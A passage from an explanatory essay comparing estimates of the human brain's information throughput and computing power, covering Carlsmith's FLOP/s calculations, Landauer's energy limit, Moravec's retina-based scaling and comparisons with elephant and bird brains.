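14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

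Zheng and Meister started from behavior instead. They imagined a person who memorizes 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years, and calculated a total of about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. That is about nine billion times smaller than von Neumann's total, despite assuming a longer life. The whole difference comes from the rate, because von Neumann counted signals arriving at every cell, most of which the person never notices, while Zheng and Meister counted only what a memory champion could recall.

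*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) gives an estimate in between. It starts from 200,000 bits of consciously distinguishable sensation at each moment. At 15 moments per second, that comes to about 9.5 × 10^15 bits over 100 years.

One check on these estimates is the brain's storage capacity. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and Zheng and Meister use an estimate that the strength of each can represent about 5 bits. This gives a total of 5 × 10^14 bits, which they regard as a generous upper limit. Von Neumann's figure is over 500,000 times larger, so if memories reside mainly in synapses, the brain must discard almost everything he counted. The estimate from conscious sensation also exceeds the limit, by a factor of about 19.

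Landauer (1986) instead estimated the size of human memory from the rates at which people learn and forget, and arrived at around 10^9 bits. This is about a thirtieth of Zheng and Meister's figure, as expected, since they assumed a champion's pace and no forgetting.

Zheng and Meister's figure would be too low if people learn a lot without noticing. They reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world in which lines ran within about 20 degrees of the vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, however many images the kittens saw. This is a good reply to the idea that every image leaves a detailed trace in the brain, but it applies less to skills such as riding a bicycle, which people learn through thousands of small corrections they can't describe. Nobody has shown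 how many bits such a skill takes up.

### Will faster computers do everything better?

Zheng and Meister also consider it clear that machines will excel at every task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years." They write that roads suit creatures that think at 10 bits per second, and that once the last human driver retires, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that think at thousands of bits per second.

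The prediction may be right, but the reason they give doesn't support it. Machines passed 10 bits per second long ago. Suppose a photocopier takes three seconds to copy a handwritten page of 300 words. At the 5 bits per word used for the typist, the page contains 1,500 bits, so the photocopier handles 500 bits per second, 50 times the typist's rate. But the typist has to recognize each handwritten letter, which the photocopier can't do, and the rate in bits per second doesn't measure how difficult that is.

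Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, which means extracting 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. Computers could easily produce 10 bits per second decades earlier, but producing the right 10 bits reliably took a suitable program and about a million training photographs as well as faster hardware.

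The rest of their paper gives a further reason for doubt. Its central puzzle is that the brain has far more hardware than its slow behavior seems to need. They cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions, and calculate that the front part of the human cortex has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. Yet people still make decisions one at a time. If so much extra capacity doesn't raise a brain's throughput, one can't assume that doubling a computer's capacity will improve everything it does.

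In some tasks, speed helps a program win. Zheng and Meister mention that programs competing against people in the strategy game StarCraft have to slow their actions to a human pace. Without that rule, a program could win partly by giving more orders per second. The contest is more informative with the rule, because a program that wins at a human pace must be choosing better actions. A claim about machine capability in every human task would require evidence of better choices in each task.

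### Would a faster link help people keep up with AI?

Elon Musk uses the slowness of human communication to argue for brain implants. In a 2018 interview, he said his company Neuralink aimed to let people live in symbiosis with AI through a high-bandwidth connection to the brain. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said, explaining that communicating through the fingers is too slow.

An implant would speed up communication only if people formed thoughts faster than their fingers could express them. Zheng and Meister call this belief the "Musk illusion." A person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, which feels like having all of them at once, but the thoughts come one after another. They predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

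Their best evidence is that speedcubers take in the cube no faster than their hands can solve it. The game of Twenty Questions supports the same conclusion, since a player who can think of any of about a million things in a few seconds is choosing at 10 bits per second or less, without moving at all. Both tests, though, depend on something the person later does or says. Jiang doubts that a much faster stream of thought exists but accepts that the existing measurements, all made through natural bodies, can't rule it out.

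Implants so far have been slower than hands. One that decodes imagined handwriting reached 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one that decodes attempted speech reached 62 words per minute, about half the typist's speed. These results don't refute Musk, since the devices may improve. They can already help people who can't speak or move. But a better device would have to do more than read additional neurons. Jiang points out that the brain prepares many words that a person never says, so the user would have to choose and confirm which ones to send. As the readings improve, choosing takes up a larger share of the time.

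People may be able to receive information from a computer faster than they can send it. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper about working with AI agents, estimates that a person can send an agent at most about 20 bits per second, which is near the rate of speech, but argues that an agent can show a person far more in a diagram than in a paragraph. More information on the screen doesn't mean the person takes in more, since people read at only 28 to 45 bits per second. A good diagram probably helps mostly by letting people find the few bits they need.

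A slow link also matters less when the machine at the other end is capable. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralyzed person telling a robot to bring a beer to her lips. If the robot can predict her likely requests, a few words are enough, and the robot works out the hundreds of small movements itself. Ten bits can select one of about 1,000 plans, whether each plan takes a second or a year to carry out. People may fall behind AI because they can't judge the plans well enough, and a faster connection would not fix that.

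## Converting the activity of neurons into computer operations

Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s. He multiplied the number of signals that pass between neurons each second by the number of machine operations needed to reproduce the effect of each signal. The number of signals is uncertain by a factor of about 100. The number of operations per signal is much more uncertain, because it depends on how much of a neuron's biology matters for thinking.

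### Synapses, spikes and operations

The first part of the calculation covers signals arriving at synapses. Carlsmith multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average and that each spike takes 1 to 100 operations. The lowest and highest results are

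10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers a lower rate because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the available energy limits neurons in the cortex to an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13, more than the whole body.

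The low figure of one operation per spike is enough if the computer only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Real synapses, however, release their chemicals on only some of the spikes that reach them, and their effect on the next neuron builds up and fades over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for that rise and fall, plus at least 10 for learning. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers both and leaves some room for error, but nobody has measured it.

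At least nine earlier authors made similar calculations, with results from about 10^12 to 10^17. All nine assigned some unit of computation to each spike at a synapse, and their results differ mainly because they assumed different firing rates and numbers of synapses. Their apparent agreement therefore doesn't show that spikes are the right thing to count, and if they aren't, all nine estimates are wrong.

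The calculation also assumes that a synapse requires no operations between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond. At one operation per update, this requires 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the figure for one operation per spike. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mentions another option, counting one operation each time a neuron or connection could fire, whether or not it does.

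Carlsmith allows up to 100 more operations per spike for learning. He expects the brain's other signals to add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, which are larger signaling molecules that spread between cells. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of them take part in signaling, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

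### The cost of deciding to fire

A model also has to compute whether a neuron spikes, given all the input that has arrived at its synapses. This computation can matter even though each neuron has thousands of synapses to simulate. A neuron could fire at any moment, so most models recalculate its state hundreds or thousands of times per second, even if it spikes only once in that time.

For example, a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. For a whole brain, that makes

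13 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Carlsmith makes the same calculation for simpler and more complicated models:

| Model of a neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit used in AI | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 per millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to one cortical neuron | 10^7 per millisecond | 10^21 |
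| Detailed biophysical model | perhaps 10^10 per millisecond | perhaps 10^24 |

A simple unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to imitate the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the flow of charged particles through channels in the cell's membrane, but treats the cell as a single compartment. A more detailed model divides the cell into many compartments, each with its own voltage.

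The estimates in the table span a factor of 100 billion, although the number of neurons is the same in each. Modeling the brain in more detail would widen the range. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the random behavior of every molecule in a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s.

The 10^21 in the fourth row comes from work by Beniaguev and colleagues. They gave random inputs to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. They needed a seven-layer network, which performs about 9 million multiplications and as many additions to predict one millisecond. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

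This is the best evidence Carlsmith found that a single neuron does something complicated. He gives it limited weight, partly because the researchers themselves thought a smaller network might do the job. Predicting something can also take far more computing than the thing could ever perform. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test in which researchers would try to teach a living neuron a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

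Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect lower ones. Much of the extra complexity comes from a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, which can process signals before passing them on. Suppose a simple neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then spends 10 operations deciding how to respond, for a total of 1,010. A more realistic neuron has 10 branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and spends 10 operations on its own response. The cell body combines the 10 results and responds in turn:

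10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations

That is only 11% more computation. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more branches than inputs, so the computation rises at most about elevenfold. However, both models in this comparison process every input at every time step. Compared with an estimate that counts only the spikes that arrive, recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could still multiply the computation by 100 or more.

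### Why the choice of model is still open

Neuroscientists can't yet record everything that arrives at a neuron in a living brain, so they can't fully check a model of how it responds. They also don't know what most circuits in the brain are for, so if a model predicts 90% of a neuron's spikes, they can't tell whether the spikes it misses are the ones that matter.

One circuit whose purpose neuroscientists do know is a group of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Single-compartment models reproduce its rhythms well. Researchers who studied more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of part of the circuit found that very different synapse strengths could produce similar rhythms, so a working copy doesn't need to get every detail right. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details also help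 the animal move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do. Whether the simple model is good enough therefore depends on whether the task includes changing rhythms.

Where evidence is lacking, some researchers start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for proof that they can safely leave something out. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains, participants favored a level of detail that would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's impression is that a substantial fraction, and perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists with an opinion would consider even the Hodgkin-Huxley model more than enough. The workshop participants were not a random sample, and Carlsmith says the experts he consulted were not either.

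Newer work provides more estimates of the computation each model requires. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron's voltage builds up, leaks away and triggers a spike at a fixed threshold. For 10^11 neurons, that is 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives about 5 operations per millisecond for the same model and about 28 per tenth of a millisecond for a more flexible one called AdEx, or 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. All these figures fall within Carlsmith's range, but they don't establish whether the models capture what a neuron contributes to thought.

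Ma and Guo (2026) calculate much higher figures in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They put the brain's maximum computing power at 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s by one method and 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s by another. They model the brain as clusters of neurons, with each cluster arranged on a sphere. In this model, the neurons' combined firing usually settles into long repeating patterns, and Ma and Guo argue that the brain stores and processes information in these patterns.

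The first method converts spikes into operations. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a rule for this in the same type of model. Each spike counts as one fewer operation than the neuron has synapses, because that is how many additions it takes to combine the inputs. Ma and Guo assume 86 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each. At one spike per second, the rule gives about 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, in the middle of Carlsmith's range. Ma and Guo's figure of 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s would require every neuron to fire about 4,000 times per second, but the highest rate in one set of recordings from cortex tissue was 453 times per second. Their figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on what their model allows than as an estimate of what brains do.

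### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform any mental task the brain can, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that doing so requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He bases these conclusions mainly on the calculations above, and to a lesser extent on estimates that scale up from the retina and visual cortex.

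He uses a bridge to illustrate the difference between "enough" and "required." If a brick bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build another one there. But a better design might need only half as many, and counting the bricks in the existing bridge doesn't reveal the minimum. Similarly, a person uses a huge number of spikes to multiply two long numbers in their head, but a computer needs only one operation.

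How much computing is equivalent to the brain depends on what that computing is supposed to achieve. "Equivalent to the brain" could mean the least computing that performs the same tasks by any method, the least that performs them in a brainlike way, or the least for which engineers could realistically find the software. These numbers could be very different, so the statement that the brain "runs at 10^15 FLOP/s" is a stronger claim than Carlsmith makes.

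Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the brain's tasks, however the brain performs them. This is his reply to critics, who often object that brains are nothing like computers because they are noisy, have no central clock and don't work with digits. It answers the general objection well, but particular differences can still change his estimate. An analog circuit can add two currents by joining two wires, whereas a digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers. If the brain depends on many such shortcuts, a digital copy will need more computation than a count of spikes suggests.

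A computer with enough FLOP/s also needs enough memory and the right software. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every time step. In 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them matched Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody had software to run on them that could do everything a person can. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures to estimate how much computing it would take to train such software.

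### A limit from the brain's energy supply

Another method avoids choosing a neuron model. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. (The principle takes its name from the physicist Rolf Landauer, not from the Landauer who estimated the size of human memory.) At body temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain's 20 watts amount to 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

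20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

A perfectly efficient computer using as much power as the brain could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each floating-point operation erased just one bit, or about 10^21 FLOP/s if each erased 8 bits.

This limits how many ordinary operations such a computer could perform, but it doesn't strictly limit how many operations would be needed to match the brain. Some long computations don't have to erase any bits. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number can take an enormous amount of work, but the answer contains the same information as the question, so in principle no information has to be erased. If the brain did a lot of computing without erasing bits, a digital computer might need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match it.

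Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit, and some were confident that it is far lower. By one estimate from 1998, synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy. Carlsmith thinks the limit is probably right but notes that the experts' best arguments rely more on the properties of brain tissue than on Landauer's principle.

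Ma and Guo reach a different figure for the brain's efficiency, 79%. They calculate that its computing needs at least 2.37 watts and compare this with an estimate that it spends about 3 watts on computing and communication. They take the result as support for their estimate of the brain's computing power, but they calculated the 2.37 watts from that same estimate. If the brain performed 10^15 FLOP/s instead, the same method would give an efficiency thousands of times lower, so the 79% can't show which estimate of computing power is right.

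### Counting messages instead of operations

*Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, proposes a unit that makes the conversion factor unnecessary. The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, a computer explores a large random network by following every link (or "edge"), and its score is the number of links it follows per second. This measures how well a machine moves data, which often limits large computers more than arithmetic does.

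A brain can't run the benchmark that measures traversed edges per second (TEPS), but it does send signals along links. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. This is Carlsmith's calculation without its last and most doubtful step. In 2014 the best supercomputer scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low end of the brain's estimated range.

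This comparison doesn't depend on how many operations a spike is worth, but it assumes that a spike is equivalent to one step along a link. AI Impacts argues that this assumption is safer, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages and the information in them is fairly easy to measure. Each neuron has about 3,600 to 6,400 connections, compared with 32 for each point in the test network. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference, since the time to explore a network depends mostly on its total number of links. The result leaves out everything that happens inside a neuron, so AI Impacts suggests treating it as the minimum communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing.

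AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) converts the result back into operations and gets 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The conversion uses a ratio of about 600 floating-point operations for every link followed, which AI Impacts found in a small number of computers. Unlike Carlsmith's method, this one assumes that the brain resembles a computer in its balance between calculating and communicating. The calculation gives no evidence that evolution produced the same balance that engineers chose for their machines.

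### Trying the method on a computer chip

Counting a machine's parts can greatly overestimate its computing power. Carlsmith tried this method on the V100, the $10,000 graphics chip, whose power is already known. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

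The mistake comes from counting at too low a level, since one multiplication takes many transistors. Simulating at too low a level also wastes computation. Programmers once simulated every transistor in the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and game consoles. The original ran at about a million ticks per second. The simulation ran at only about a thousand ticks per second on a computer about a thousand times as fast as the original, so each simulated tick took about a million of the newer computer's ticks.

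People who want to play old games rarely need this much detail. An emulator (a program that lets one computer run another's software) can reproduce what each instruction does and ignore the transistors, which takes far less computing power. Some games rely on the exact timing of the original hardware, so an accurate emulator has to copy more detail and needs a faster computer. The computing power needed to emulate a console depends on which games have to work. Emulator writers can work out how much detail to include from the original engineers' documentation of the instructions and from what goes wrong in games, but neuroscientists have no such documentation for the brain.

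Neuroscientists who could record every neuron in a brain might still not know which details a model has to include. Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard neuroscience methods to study a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns, but the methods didn't give them a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

The chip examples suggest that counting synapses and spikes could greatly overestimate how much computing the brain's tasks need. A brain may well contain the same kind of excess, since the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons can often be summarized with about ten variables. But a model can also be too simple to work, and then the amount of computing it uses doesn't show how much would be enough.

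The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that having enough computing power to model every neuron in an animal doesn't guarantee a simulation that behaves like the animal. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Running a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, far less than a laptop can provide. Yet when Carlsmith wrote his report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build one, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

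## Scaling up from one part of the brain to the whole

Moravec arrived at his figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain by counting the instructions that robot programs needed to do the job of one piece of nerve tissue, then scaling up to the whole brain. Like emulators, these programs reproduced the tissue's function without modeling its neurons.

### Moravec's calculation

The piece he chose was the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibers connect it to the rest of the brain, and in Moravec's account each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in a comparable video image. Moravec assumed that the retina processes about ten images per second:

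1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

He took the brain's volume as 1,500 cubic centimeters, about 100,000 times the retina's:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

This works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

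The method's great advantage is that it doesn't require a theory of the neuron. When a commenter objected that Moravec had ignored structures inside the cell, Moravec replied that the retina's output already reflects every mechanism that contributes to it, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects." His answer is good as long as the programs do everything the retina does and the rest of the brain resembles the retina in the relevant way.

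### Larger by what measure?

The factor of 100,000 is a ratio of volumes, but Moravec's essay also gives numbers of neurons, about 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by neurons instead gives a factor of 1,000, which lowers the estimate to 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure.

His volume ratio doesn't fit his own description of the retina either. He wrote that it is less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A square centimeter of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimeters, and the brain's 1,500 cubic centimeters is about 30,000 times that. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina would have to cover less than a third of a square centimeter.

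Real retinas have a much larger area than Moravec supposed, but they are also thinner. Kolb's *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina* gives an area of 1,094 square millimeters, or about 11 square centimeters. *Determination of retinal surface area* (2017) reports an average of 1,363 square millimeters from magnetic resonance scans of 73 adults. The average thickness is about 0.2 millimeters, according to eOphtha's *Anatomy of retina*. Kolb's area and this thickness give a volume of about 0.22 cubic centimeters, so the brain is roughly 7,000 times as large as the retina. Using the larger area from the scans lowers the ratio to about 5,500.

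Carlsmith adds ratios for energy use and for synapses. He also raises the upper end of the neuron ratio to 10,000, since most of the retina's cells are rods, which matter mainly in dim light. Applied to Moravec's 1,000 MIPS, the ratios give very different brains:

| Quantity compared | Brain ÷ retina | Estimate for the brain (million MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 |
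| Volume, from measured retinas | 5,500 to 7,000 | 5.5 to 7 |
| Volume, from Moravec's dimensions | 30,000 | 30 |
| Volume, as Moravec stated it | 100,000 | 100 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 100 to 1,000 |

Moravec defended scaling by volume in an exchange published with the essay. Anders Sandberg, who later coauthored the brain simulation estimates with Bostrom, argued for counting neurons instead, because the retina is unusually flat and highly specialized. He thought this would raise Moravec's estimate, but it lowers it. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and material. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells.

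This hypothesis about evolution can't be tested on the retina alone. A single piece of tissue has one volume, one number of neurons and one number of synapses, so its computing requirement could scale with any of them. Finding out which would require a second region where the three occur in different proportions.

The choice between scaling by mass and scaling by neurons matters because brain regions differ so much in how many neurons they have for their mass. The human cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only 10% of its mass. If a program could do everything the cerebellum does at 10 million MIPS, scaling by mass would give about 97 million MIPS for the whole brain, and scaling by neurons would give about 12 million. The order reverses for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which has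 82% of the mass and 19% of the neurons. A program that matched the cortex at 10 million MIPS would imply 12 million for the whole brain by mass and 53 million by neurons.

### What it takes to copy a retina

The other half of the calculation, the 1,000 MIPS, has also become less certain, because neuroscientists now know that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adjusts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump.

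Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the retinal neurons whose fibers make up the optic nerve. Moravec's figures work out to 1,000 calculations per second for each ganglion cell. Carlsmith estimates about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell for a network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues and about 10^8 for one by Batty and colleagues. For a retina with a million ganglion cells, the total is 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these totals up to the whole brain by the various ratios gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, mostly above the range Carlsmith gets from synapses and spikes.

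Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the higher numbers, and the first network shows why. It takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one cell's output, but nearly all of that goes into processing the image, which other cells can share. In a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, this works out to about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith's figure of 10^7 FLOP/s per cell assumes that 2,500 cells share one network, which nobody had tried. The network also processes only a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels, yet it uses about as much computing as a program that classifies ten much larger color photographs per second, so it may use far more than the task requires.

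The two approaches also have different goals. Moravec wanted to know what it takes to extract useful information from an image, while the networks are meant to reproduce the signals of particular cells. The first might be enough for a robot, but an artificial retina wired to a patient's optic nerve would need something closer to the second. But the networks were trained on only a narrow range of images and still made errors, so a complete copy could need even more computing.

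### Kasparov's share of a brain

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had 256 special chess chips, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to examine positions as fast, a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS Moravec estimated for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which would have made the two players evenly matched in computing power as well as in skill.

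But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The calculation is

brain = 3 million MIPS ÷ share of the brain applied to chess

so a share of one thirtieth gives about 90 million MIPS, close to the estimate it was meant to support. A share of one third would give 9 million, close to the estimate from the measured size of the retina. One three-hundredth would give 900 million, near the top of the range for synapses. Someone who preferred any of these figures could find a share to match it and call the result confirmation.

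The match is slight evidence against the lowest estimate, 1 million MIPS for the whole brain. If that estimate were right, Deep Blue would have used three times the computing power of Kasparov's entire brain to play about as well as he did. The estimate could still be right, because Deep Blue relied on a huge search and may have needed far more computation than a better method would.

The comparison also assumes that a person and a program need similar amounts of computing for the same task, which isn't true of multiplying large numbers. If someone spent 30 seconds and a thirtieth of their brain on a multiplication that takes a computer one operation, Moravec's reasoning would imply that the whole brain is equivalent to a computer performing one operation per second. Carlsmith notes that evolution didn't shape the brain for multiplication or board games, and considers recognizing objects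 a fairer test of the brain's abilities.

### From image recognition to the visual cortex

The visual cortex is the part of the cortex that receives signals from the eyes, through a relay deeper in the brain. In some neural networks that recognize objects in photographs, units in the early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do many neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. Cadena and colleagues used a network trained to classify images to predict the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys, and it accounted for about half of the variation that a model could explain.

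Carlsmith tried to turn this resemblance into an estimate. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, needs about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognize about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Two more numbers are necessary: how much more computing a network would need to be fully as good as a person, and what share of the brain does this work. Then

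brain = 10^10 FLOP/s × correction for human level ÷ share of the brain

For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed a correction of 100. He also assumed that classifying images uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Image classification would then use 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His other assumptions widen the range to between 10^13 and about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

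He describes these inputs as very made-up, with good reason. The visual cortex does much more than classify images. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements, and its response to the same picture changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. "Human level" is also hard to define. People recognize far more than 1,000 kinds of things, including particular mugs and faces, and the networks Carlsmith considered did much worse on photographs unlike those they were trained on. The choice of task also matters a great deal, because a leading program of the time for locating several objects in an image used 300 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2.

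The share of the brain may not be a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow doesn't do any definite fraction of what legs do, so even "at least a millionth" isn't a safe answer. If a network's image recognition relates to vision in the same way, choosing a very small share doesn't make the estimate cautious.

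Carlsmith still takes the result as weak evidence that his range based on synapses and spikes isn't far too low. An estimate much above 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 provides only about a thousandth of the computing needed to match 1% of V1, which he finds somewhat surprising. Similar estimates he collected from other authors, based on speech recognition, translation and locating sounds, range from 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s. They also depend on a guess about how much of the brain performs each task.

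### Do animals with bigger brains think better?

Comparing species is one way to check whether volume or neuron count better measures what a brain can do. Moravec himself turned to another species when another commenter complained that he overrated computing power. He asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence, since its brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's.

Elephants are a problem for his rule. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant:

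| | African elephant | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the brain | 4.6 kg | about 1.5 kg |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |

Scaling by volume would put an elephant's brain at about 300 million MIPS, three times the human figure, and scaling by total neurons would give the same ratio. Humans come out ahead only when the comparison is limited to neurons in the cortex. The elephant's cortex has more than twice the mass of a human one, but its neurons are much larger and farther apart. The cerebellum contains 97.5% of the elephant's neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that these neurons may process signals from the trunk or help elephants communicate through very low-pitched sound.

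The researchers conclude that people outthink elephants because they have more neurons in the cortex. This is plausible, but the same group had earlier proposed that ability follows the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and elephants have about three times as many of those as people. The group narrowed its rule after the elephant count contradicted it, so that count can't also serve as an independent test of the narrower rule. Some separate evidence suggests that neurons in the cerebellum matter less for reasoning. Carlsmith mentions reports of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence seemed only mildly affected, although other researchers dispute some of these reports.

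Adjusting brain size for body size doesn't solve the problem. The usual measure divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans rank first with a score of 7 or 8, whales and dolphins score around 3, and African elephants score 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. But the measure also ranks capuchin monkeys above the great apes, which are more flexible in their behavior.

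Birds provide stronger evidence against judging ability by brain volume. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) examined 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds had, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is about the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque monkey's is about the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, the part most closely associated with intelligent behavior (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'*, 2016). Crows and some parrots can match great apes on certain mental tasks, which would be very puzzling if ability depended on volume.

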